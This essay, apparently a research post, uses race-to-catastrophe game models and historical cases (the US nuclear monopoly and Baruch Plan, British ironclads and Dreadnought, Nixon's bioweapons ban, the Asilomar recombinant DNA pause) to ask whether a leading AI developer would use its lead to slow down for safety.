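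This can fail if the rival is slow to notice that a firm has stopped. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped loses customers to the rival and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster occurs. Similarly, if each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are in fact rational.

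*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) allows firms to pause and resume. Of these models, it comes closest to asking what a leader would do with its lead. Safety research raises a "safety threshold" at a constant speed *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a firm can raise its capability. There is no danger while the best AI model is below the threshold. Above it, the danger grows or stays level as the gap widens, and it continues during a pause because the AI model already exists.

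The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In "racing", both firms always go as fast as they can. In "pacing", a follower races to catch up, while a leader that isn't too far above the threshold stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Sometimes the leader races a little further before stopping. Once both firms are on the threshold, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

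Four things determine which pattern can last: the danger of racing, the speed *g* of safety research, the rate *α* at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and the rate *β* at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. Danger here means the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the true, changing risk. The right-hand column of the table uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

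| What firms can settle into | Danger of racing | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 |
| Either racing or pacing | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pacing | Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 |

An example of the middle case is a danger of 0.9 with the discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use. Two firms level on the threshold would each get a value of 0.40 by pacing forever and about 0.34 by racing, so both prefer to pace. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader gets slightly less by slowing down (0.340) than by racing straight away (0.345). The leader would therefore race if it expected its rival to keep racing, but would pause if it expected the rival to stop after drawing level.

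A leader far above the threshold never pauses in this model. Waiting for safety to catch up would take too long, cost too much profit and leave the firm exposed to the danger the whole time. So the firm is least willing to wait when safety is furthest behind, which is when people outside the firm would most want it to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms keep their newest models secret for a time, as AI companies do. If the danger is in the middle range, pacing may last only if this delay is short enough, but if the danger is high enough, firms keep pacing however long the delay is. A firm that secretly races for *L* months before its rival finds out gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) months at full speed. With a six-month delay and *g* = 0.5, the lead is three months, about as long as real leads between American companies.

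Some of the model's simplifications may make its firms more reckless than real ones. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to hold back. Safety research also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A real leader could use its pause to speed up that research, and in the model faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

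Other simplifications make them look too cautious. One is that there are only two firms, and another is that both know exactly how dangerous their technology is. A real chief executive who believes the company's current AI system is safe has no reason to wait, whatever the true risk.

### When the models predict a slowdown

The models disagree about how much a long lead matters, but they do suggest when a leader would slow down:

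- The leader gains little by staying further ahead. This is what makes the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* give up its advantage, and a large enough profit from keeping it reverses the result.
- The follower gives up, or would rather lose safely than win dangerously. In patent races the first is enough to make the leader relax, though it slows down only to save money.
- A disaster would cost the leader more than it could gain by going further.
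- The leader expects its rival to stop when it catches up. If the danger is only moderate, the rival also has to see the slowdown quickly.
- Safety research is close enough behind to catch up during a pause that the leader can afford.

A longer lead helps most with the last of these, because the leader can wait longer before its rival draws level. It can also discourage a follower, at least in a race for a single prize. But a longer lead doesn't make a rival trustworthy once the rival has caught up, and it may increase the profit the leader would give up by pausing. In the 1983 example with invented numbers, the firm's expected profit rises from 10 when it is level to 85 when it is two steps ahead. That leader has plenty of room to slow down, but it also has much more to lose if it slows so much that the follower catches up.

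## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly?

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Leads between AI companies last a few months, so the Americans had far more time to be careful than any AI developer has had. In the patent-race models, a secure leader slows down to save money. The United States also slowed down for about two years, but mostly unintentionally. It offered to give up its bombs on terms that the Soviet Union refused, and it kept building them during the talks.

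### After the German threat faded

The United States began the Manhattan Project out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *Always the Target*, a history from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, says that the refugee physicists who were so important to the project all joined because of Germany. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany posed no atomic threat. The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that the race was an illusion, because the Nazis had decided against a project on the American scale, and warns AI developers against the same mistake.

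The news did not slow the work, and only one scientist is known to have left over it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had come with a British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then American allies, and thousands of them were dying every day in the war against Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

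Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and those who gave this reason thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

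Secrecy also kept Rotblat's doubts from spreading. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file of accusations that Rotblat planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily refuted them, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project a reason to continue until August 1945. But fear of Germany had justified the hurry, and by the time that fear faded, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, already saw the Soviet Union as a rival. An AI company that races because of one particular competitor might also find a new reason to race if that competitor dropped out.

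### How large was the arsenal?

The size of the early American stockpile was secret for decades. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the figures for these years in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Some reference works still print higher numbers. The last column of this table comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and the other columns come from the Department of Energy (1993).

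| Year | Warheads in stock | Built that year | Older, higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 369 |

Both counts start very low and rise steeply from 1948, before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

Even the lower totals overstate what the country could have used at short notice. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) says that in 1946 Groves had fewer than a dozen bomb cores (the pieces of plutonium or enriched uranium that produce the explosion) and was struggling to keep the factories that could make more running.

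On 1 January 1947, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the nuclear program from the army. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes what it inherited. Los Alamos was "but a shell" of the wartime laboratory. Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945, and its temporary buildings were falling apart. The three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, were wearing out because their graphite had swollen and distorted the tubes that held the uranium. The army had shut down the oldest early in 1946 and ran the other two at reduced power to make them last.

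The Commission treated the number of bombs as too secret to write down. When its scientific advisers met in February 1947, they closed their notebooks while a commissioner recited the figures. On 3 April the commissioners gave President Harry Truman a report with a blank space where the number should have been, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, said it aloud. The United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, but none was ready to use. The civilian teams that knew how to assemble the bombs had broken up, and the soldiers who were to replace those teams had not finished their training.

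Truman was visibly shocked to learn how few atomic bombs the United States had. He had led the only country with the bomb for some twenty months without knowing this. The leader of a race has to judge how far behind its rivals are, but Truman had also misjudged the size of his own country's arsenal.

### Restraint, neglect or shortage?

The armed forces wanted many more bombs than the country had, so the small size of the arsenal doesn't show self-control. In September 1945 the air force asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. In the spring of 1947 the military chiefs and the secretaries of war and the navy called the supply "not adequate" for the country's security.

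Shortages explain much of the gap. Norris, Cochran and Arkin blame the slow start on scarce materials and laborious production. The Atomic Energy Commission expected to receive 3,125 tons of uranium oxide in the year to April 1948, most of it from a single mine in the Belgian Congo. It expected to put nearly all of this directly into production. The Hanford plants recovered the plutonium from used reactor fuel but pumped the remaining uranium into underground waste tanks.

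Neglect explains much of the rest. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Los Alamos worked during the war on two improvements that would get more explosive power from the same material. It would have introduced both in the autumn of 1945 if the war had continued, but after the war they remained designs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the Commission's scientific advisers. He concluded in February 1947 that there had been "no real exploration of new weapons" since the autumn of 1945. The army had been reluctant to begin long projects under its wartime powers. Congress did not pass the law creating the Commission until August 1946, and the Senate was still arguing about Lilienthal's appointment in April 1947.

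The tests of these years followed the same pattern. In July 1946 the United States exploded two bombs of the Nagasaki type at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to see what they would do to warships. *Operation SANDSTONE*, a Los Alamos history, notes that these tests did nothing to improve the bomb. They used up two bombs, and the stockpile held nine at the end of that year. The United States did not test the better designs until the Sandstone tests in the spring of 1948. Two of those designs replaced all the older ones, which immediately raised the total explosive power of the stockpile by 75%.

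Oppenheimer would have liked to work on nuclear power, which he hoped would turn atomic energy from a threat into a promise. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, shared that hope but thought the international situation was too dangerous. The government's advisers put weapons first, most of them from a sense of duty rather than enthusiasm. They did this two and a half years before the first Soviet test, so the United States decided to speed up its weapons work while it still had a monopoly.

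From 1945 to 1947, the United States did less weapons research than it could have, but it did not use its lead for safety work. Few of the scientists it released went to work on the dangers of the bomb, and many returned to their universities. If an AI company stopped training new models, its researchers would likewise not start working on alignment unless someone gave them that job.

### The plan to give up the bomb

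A few scientists and officials did try to use the monopoly to achieve lasting safety. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project and begin negotiating before an arms race started. Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such ideas became official policy within two years. Secretary of State James Byrnes had expected the bomb to help him in negotiations with the Soviets, and he became more willing to cooperate when he found that it did not.

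In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked a group of experts for a plan. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) delivered it in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The experts assumed that inspectors could not police countries that ran their own bomb-related plants. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs, though this later turned out to be technically impossible. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed.

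*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the United States transfer its nuclear plants and knowledge in stages, with the bombs last, but set no date for it to stop making bombs. The report openly acknowledged the American monopoly and considered what position the United States would be in during the transfer, and some years later if it had to abandon the plan.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan. On 14 June 1946, he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

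| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the dangerous work? | An international authority, which also owns the mines | An international authority, with mining and refining left to private companies | Each country, under a treaty that bans atomic weapons |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At the end of a staged handover | At the end of a staged handover that begins with a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
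| What happens to cheats? | Other countries see the danger early and have plants of their own | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The veto was the right of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, to block its decisions.

### Why it failed

Each plan required the other side to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would begin by revealing their uranium and their laboratories, while the Americans gave up very little. If the Americans then withdrew, they would keep what they had learned and all their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided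 whether to play. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs within months, and a Soviet veto could then block any action against a country that built new ones.

Better drafting might not have solved this. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb in the Soviet Union, and Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, opposed letting in any foreign inspectors.

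It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal by then. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of one by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets also kept negotiating for propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Baruch and his team would accept only an agreement that required no substantial American compromise. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb because the Soviet army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

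In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks and held the Bikini tests within weeks of Baruch's speech. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the plan would let the Americans continue building bombs for most of the transition.

The offer was still remarkable, because a country with sole possession of the most powerful weapon in history proposed, as official policy, to hand it over eventually. Some of the people who drafted the offer clearly meant it. But the United States would have given up little until the Soviets had opened up their country. Because the Soviets refused, nobody found out whether the United States would have handed over all its bombs.

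The United States could also have used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme by force, much as the leader in Bostrom's example disables its competitors. Several American generals favoured this, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening the Soviets with war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it did not happen. The public was tired of war, some officials thought an unprovoked attack was un-American, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. Officials also thought they had plenty of time.

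### How long did the Americans think they had?

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the basic science and keeping only the engineering and military details secret. They also doubted that the United States could monopolise the raw materials.

Groves thought the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed they lacked good uranium ore and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use the poor ore they had. In a 1948 magazine article, he called the gap between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Other analysts assumed the Soviets could not work on all the parts of a bomb at once.

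The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. That July, the CIA had estimated that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

| Forecast | Time the Soviets would need | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, 1944 | Up to four years | About right, counting from the first American test |
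| Groves, 1945 | Perhaps twenty years | Four years |
| CIA, July 1949 | One more year at least, probably four | Under two months |

Some of the error came from underestimating how quickly knowledge would spread. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets information from inside the Manhattan Project, but the Americans also published a good deal. Days after Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked and how the project had developed it. Groves supported its publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could discuss in public. He believed the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but they translated it and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, and the Soviets found it by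 comparing the two.

American officials were too confident in their lead, whereas another leader might be too unsure of its lead to pause. They expected their monopoly to last many years and saw little urgency in bargaining it away. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most did not look more than about ten years ahead and that many were confident of winning any race that came. Some even opposed a system for detecting Soviet tests. Bush and Conant's forecast would have justified much more urgency, but few policymakers acted as though they had only four years.

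### The hydrogen bomb

The next decision, about the hydrogen bomb, came after the monopoly had ended. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which American scientists then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to ignite a second reaction that fuses light ones. Adding more fuel makes the explosion larger, with no obvious limit. The United States had worked on the idea only slowly from 1946 to 1949. According to the Nuclear Museum, this was mainly because nobody could work out how to study the reaction on a large scale in a laboratory.

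The Soviet atomic test changed American priorities. According to a memorandum to Truman in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission had been reviewing its whole programme since then, with particular attention to the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build it.

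The General Advisory Committee (1949), still chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb on 30 October. The committee thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that a single bomb could devastate hundreds of square miles. Six members wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the United States could help limit the destructiveness of war by setting an example of restraint.

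Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi attached a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would very probably detect a test by another country.

Both groups relied on the remaining US lead. They argued that if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. This resembles the advice in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap to keep part of a lead in reserve, although here the reserve was military. The same report also asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so the committee was not recommending disarmament.

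Truman rejected the committee's advice and approved development of the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. Until the Soviets tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States could probably have kept the hydrogen bomb out of the world for some years by not building it, because no other country had the atomic bomb needed to ignite it. After the test, the Americans could no longer decide this alone. The committee's majority wrote that it was "by no means certain" the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but this was hard to argue two months after a Soviet atomic test that came years earlier than the CIA had expected.

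The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in November 1955. Both countries had begun high-priority programmes around the end of 1949, so an American refusal to build the bomb would probably not have stopped the Soviets. But the United States might still have been able to refuse safely. It had 841 warheads by 1952, so a delay would hardly have left it defenceless. Herbert York, a physicist who later ran a weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

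As in Fudenberg and Koh's models, much depended on whether the rival would also hold back. Fermi and Rabi proposed a way to find out, but the government did not try it before going ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

### How close is the analogy?

An atomic bomb does not act on its own, so its main danger is that people will use it. More months in the laboratory would not have reduced that danger. A misaligned AI, by contrast, could be dangerous even if everyone who used it meant well. The nearest equivalents to alignment for the bomb are therefore international control, which deals with who can use it, and weapon safety, which keeps it from exploding by accident or without permission.

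International control needed Soviet agreement, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether an AI company would do safety work it could do alone, such as testing its own model for another three months.

Weapon safety is a better match, because the United States could work on it alone. The early bombs were fairly safe from an accidental nuclear explosion because crews stored the core separately and put it in shortly before use. The unassembled bombs that alarmed Truman in 1947 were useless in an emergency, but they also could not destroy a city by accident. In the late 1950s, the military moved to sealed weapons with the core already inside, which were quicker to use. President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. In 1977, the military put into service the first bomb with a modern system to keep stray electricity from setting it off in a crash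 or fire.

These devices came 17 and 32 years after Hiroshima. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union for much of that time and had the money and engineers to work on them sooner. It did eventually develop them, which is mildly encouraging, but only after it had put thousands of weapons into service. A company that released powerful AI systems before making them safe might not have decades to finish the work.

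Some differences give an AI leader more reason to be careful than the United States had. An unaligned system threatens its own developer from the start, whereas the American bomb mainly threatened other people until the Soviets had one too. Other differences make caution harder. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries, which makes it much harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI already has great commercial value, that its accident risks are harder to see, and that other countries' progress is harder to check. Countries failed to reach an agreement in 1946 even though everyone knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

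RAND concludes that no earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, is a perfect model for governing AI. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, still considers the bomb a useful case because its makers knew in advance that it might transform the world. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one case's outcome. One historian they cite thinks that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The decisions people made along the way are better evidence than the outcome, and in most of them the Americans tried to keep their lead.

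The United States may have had less reason to keep its nuclear lead than an AI company would have to keep its own. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, while nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Even so, the American and Soviet stockpiles kept growing long after the monopoly ended, and the American one had passed 10,000 warheads by 1959.

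## Which other leaders held back while ahead?

The United States kept building atomic bombs while it had a monopoly, but some other leaders have held back. In the 1850s the British navy avoided introducing a new type of warship, in 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, and in 1974 a group of biologists paused some of their experiments. Only the biologists stopped so that they could make their work safer before continuing.

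### Letting France build ironclads first

In the 1850s Britain had the world's largest navy, so an invention that made existing warships obsolete would hurt Britain more than anyone else. Admiral Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the navy's ship designs, set out the resulting policy in 1858. He wrote that a country with so many ships had no interest in introducing a new and very costly type until a foreign power forced it to, but that it then had to respond.

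By March 1858 the British had a design for a seagoing ironclad, a new type of steam warship with iron armour, but did not build it. The naval historian Andrew Lambert (1998) argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain deliberately let France go first because it had a much larger shipbuilding industry and could expect to outbuild the French if it ever had to.

France ordered the *Gloire* and two sister ships that same month. Britain ordered HMS *Warrior* fourteen months later.

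| Ship | Start of work | Completion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gloire* (France) | March 1858 | August 1860 | 29 |
| *Warrior* (Britain) | May 1859 (order) | October 1861 | 29 |
| *Dreadnought* (Britain) | October 1905 | December 1906 | 14 |
| *Nassau* (Germany) | July 1907 | October 1909 | 26 |

*Warrior* was much larger than *Gloire*, but it took just as long from order to completion, so Britain stayed fourteen months behind. Britain's advantage was that it could build more ironclads at once than France could.

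Britain's lead in finished ships was small. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* counts 16 British and 13 French wooden steam battleships in 1855, and 58 British and 49 French in 1860. Britain was relying on its shipyards and on having enough time to use them.

The British navy's leaders disagreed about whether holding back was safe. Early in 1861, after France had ordered ten more ironclads, the admirals on the navy's governing board warned that the French might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. They wanted ten new iron ships and ten conversions of old sailing battleships. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, wanted to try *Warrior* at sea before he ordered more iron ships. In May he agreed only to convert five unfinished wooden battleships, and in September he ordered three very large iron ships.

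Lambert thinks Somerset was right. The British navy finished its first conversion, *Royal Oak*, in 1863, two years before France finished any of the ten ships it was meant to match. By 1864 Britain was clearly superior again, and the French government had lost interest in an expensive race it could not win.

Fuller (2003), in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, is less impressed. He thinks the admirals' alarm was genuine but that *Warrior* was a poor answer to it. The navy designed the ship for long ocean voyages and left its bow and stern without armour, although the danger came from just across the Channel. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". The ship also cost about a third more per ton than the original estimate. Outbuilding France worked in the end, but it was slower and more expensive than a confident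 leader might have expected.

Waiting was less risky because the British could see what the French were building. The French wanted to impress Britain into supporting their policies in Europe, so they didn't try to hide their ships, and British officials obtained detailed drawings of them. An AI company that lets a rival go first may not find out what the rival has built until the rival releases a model.

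Britain used the time to test guns and armour. This was partly sensible caution about an unproven technology, since the navy had wasted money on iron frigates in the 1840s. But the purpose of the tests was to find out which ships would win a war. By late 1862 a new British gun could shoot through a copy of *Warrior*'s armour, and French armour was weaker.

The navy held back because the new ships threatened its own position, which is different from slowing down for safety. An AI company might likewise delay a product that would ruin its existing business, and it would have no reason to spend the delay on alignment. It would also stop waiting as soon as a competitor released something similar.

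### Why Britain moved first in 1905

Britain itself made the world's existing battleships obsolete by building HMS *Dreadnought*. A typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines made it the fastest battleship in the world. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the ship was controversial because Britain had just spent an enormous amount on the older kind.

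The navy expected other countries to take this step anyway. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, British naval leaders had learned of American, Italian and Japanese plans for battleships armed only with big guns, and wanted to get ahead of them. Japan had started one five months before *Dreadnought*, but did not have enough 12-inch guns to finish it as planned. The United States ordered two in March 1906. If Britain had followed Walker's policy and waited, it might have gained only a year or two.

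Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, had *Dreadnought* built in fourteen months, partly to show that Britain could outbuild anyone. Historians disagree about what else he wanted. Arthur Marder, in an older account, saw the ship as Fisher's answer to the growing German fleet. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross (2010) thinks Fisher wanted to save money without giving up Britain's supremacy, and that he expected submarines and fast armoured cruisers to replace battleships altogether. The navy's plans for 1905 included four armoured cruisers and only one battleship.

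Germany completed *Nassau*, its first comparable battleship, 34 months after *Dreadnought*. That is far longer than any lead an AI company has today. Britain used the time to build more battleships, and the two countries kept racing until shortly before the First World War.

The navy wanted to stay ahead both when it waited in 1858 and when it hurried in 1905. A leader that holds back to protect its position may therefore do so only until it thinks someone else is about to move.

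### Giving up biological weapons

The United States began working on biological weapons during the Second World War and had usable weapons after 25 years. By the late 1960s the army had seven agents in stock, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. They were the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three microbes meant to make people ill rather than kill them, and two toxins. The army had loaded large amounts into bomblets and spray tanks, which it kept in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

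On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons completely and destroy its stocks. He limited research to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins.

Nixon said biological weapons could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". This is a safety argument, and a disease that spreads back to the country that released it is a fairly good analogy for an AI that its developer cannot control. But a six-month government review had concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had also argued that cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. This is close to the British navy's reasoning that a leader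 with an expensive arsenal has little to gain from a cheap alternative.

In the same announcement, Nixon promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile. The armed forces thought these weapons were more useful than biological ones, which suggests that military value mattered at least as much as danger.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It had no system of inspections. In 1946 the Americans had insisted on inspections before they would give up the atomic bomb, but in 1972 they thought they had little to lose if somebody cheated.

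The Soviet Union did cheat, on a huge scale. It already had a military programme, and from about 1973 it built a second one inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian pharmaceutical research. Together they eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

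Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme. The United States had stopped and said so publicly, but this did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop too. An AI company that announced a pause might have the same problem if outsiders could not check what it was doing internally.

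Nixon's decision still made the world safer in some ways. The American weapons could no longer leak or be stolen, and most countries seem to have kept to the treaty that followed. The United States could also risk being wrong about the Soviets because it still had its nuclear weapons. An AI company that fell behind would not have a second, stronger technology to rely on.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

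Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues found a much easier way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, so many laboratories could now do experiments like Berg's. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks, and on 26 July 1974 *Science* published a letter from the committee's eleven members, including Cohen and Boyer.

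The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment voluntarily:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The committee also urged caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria but did not ask for a ban. Most research in molecular biology went on as before. The committee acknowledged in its letter that nobody had shown the danger to be real, and that some of the postponed experiments would have been scientifically valuable.

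The pause lasted about seven months. In late February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with a set of precautions. They matched the laboratory's protective equipment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and they recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. Some others were delayed longer because nobody had yet bred the weakened bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued formal rules in June 1976 and approved a weakened strain of *E. coli* later that year.

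No leader had a comfortable margin. Berg, Cohen and Boyer had been first with some of the main techniques, but other groups could have caught up within months, or perhaps weeks. They asked all their rivals to stop at the same time, so they did not have to rely on their lead. As far as anyone knows, all of them stopped. NIH and similar agencies in other countries could also have cut off funding for anyone who refused.

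Scientists spent most of the pause on safety, mainly on deciding how to contain the organisms. They did much less to find out how dangerous the organisms were. In the late 1970s, years after the pause ended, NIH researchers working in a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, the army's former centre for biological weapons research, put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and tested the bacteria on mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The precautions may well have been stricter than necessary, but the seven-month pause only gave scientists time to agree on them, not to measure the danger.

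### The cases compared

| | Ironclads, 1858–61 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead was the leader? | Slightly in ships, far in shipbuilding | Unclear, since it knew little about the Soviet programme | Weeks or months |
| Did it trust its lead? | Ministers mostly did, admirals less so | It relied on nuclear weapons instead | It asked its rivals to stop too |
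| What did slowing cost? | A year or two of weakness in the Channel | Weapons that its own review thought it could do without | About seven months for some experiments |
| Did the time go into safety? | No, into guns, armour and trials | Partly, into vaccines and other defences | Yes, mostly into containment |

All three cases were chosen because a leader held back, so they can't show how often leaders do. Estimating that rate would require a list of technological races drawn up by someone who didn't know how they ended. The list would include *Dreadnought* and the atomic bomb, two races in which the leader mostly pressed on.

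A few examples are enough to show that leaders sometimes slow down. They can also suggest which conditions matter, but the cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to be sure about any one condition. The length of the lead does not seem to have mattered much. The biologists had the shortest lead and did the most safety work, whereas Britain was almost three years ahead after *Dreadnought* and did none. The leaders who held back all expected to lose little by it. Britain could catch up, the United States had better weapons, and the biologists' competitors had also stopped.

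The usual argument for an AI lead depends on the leader giving up something valuable while its rivals keep going, and then using the time for safety. None of the three leaders did all of that.

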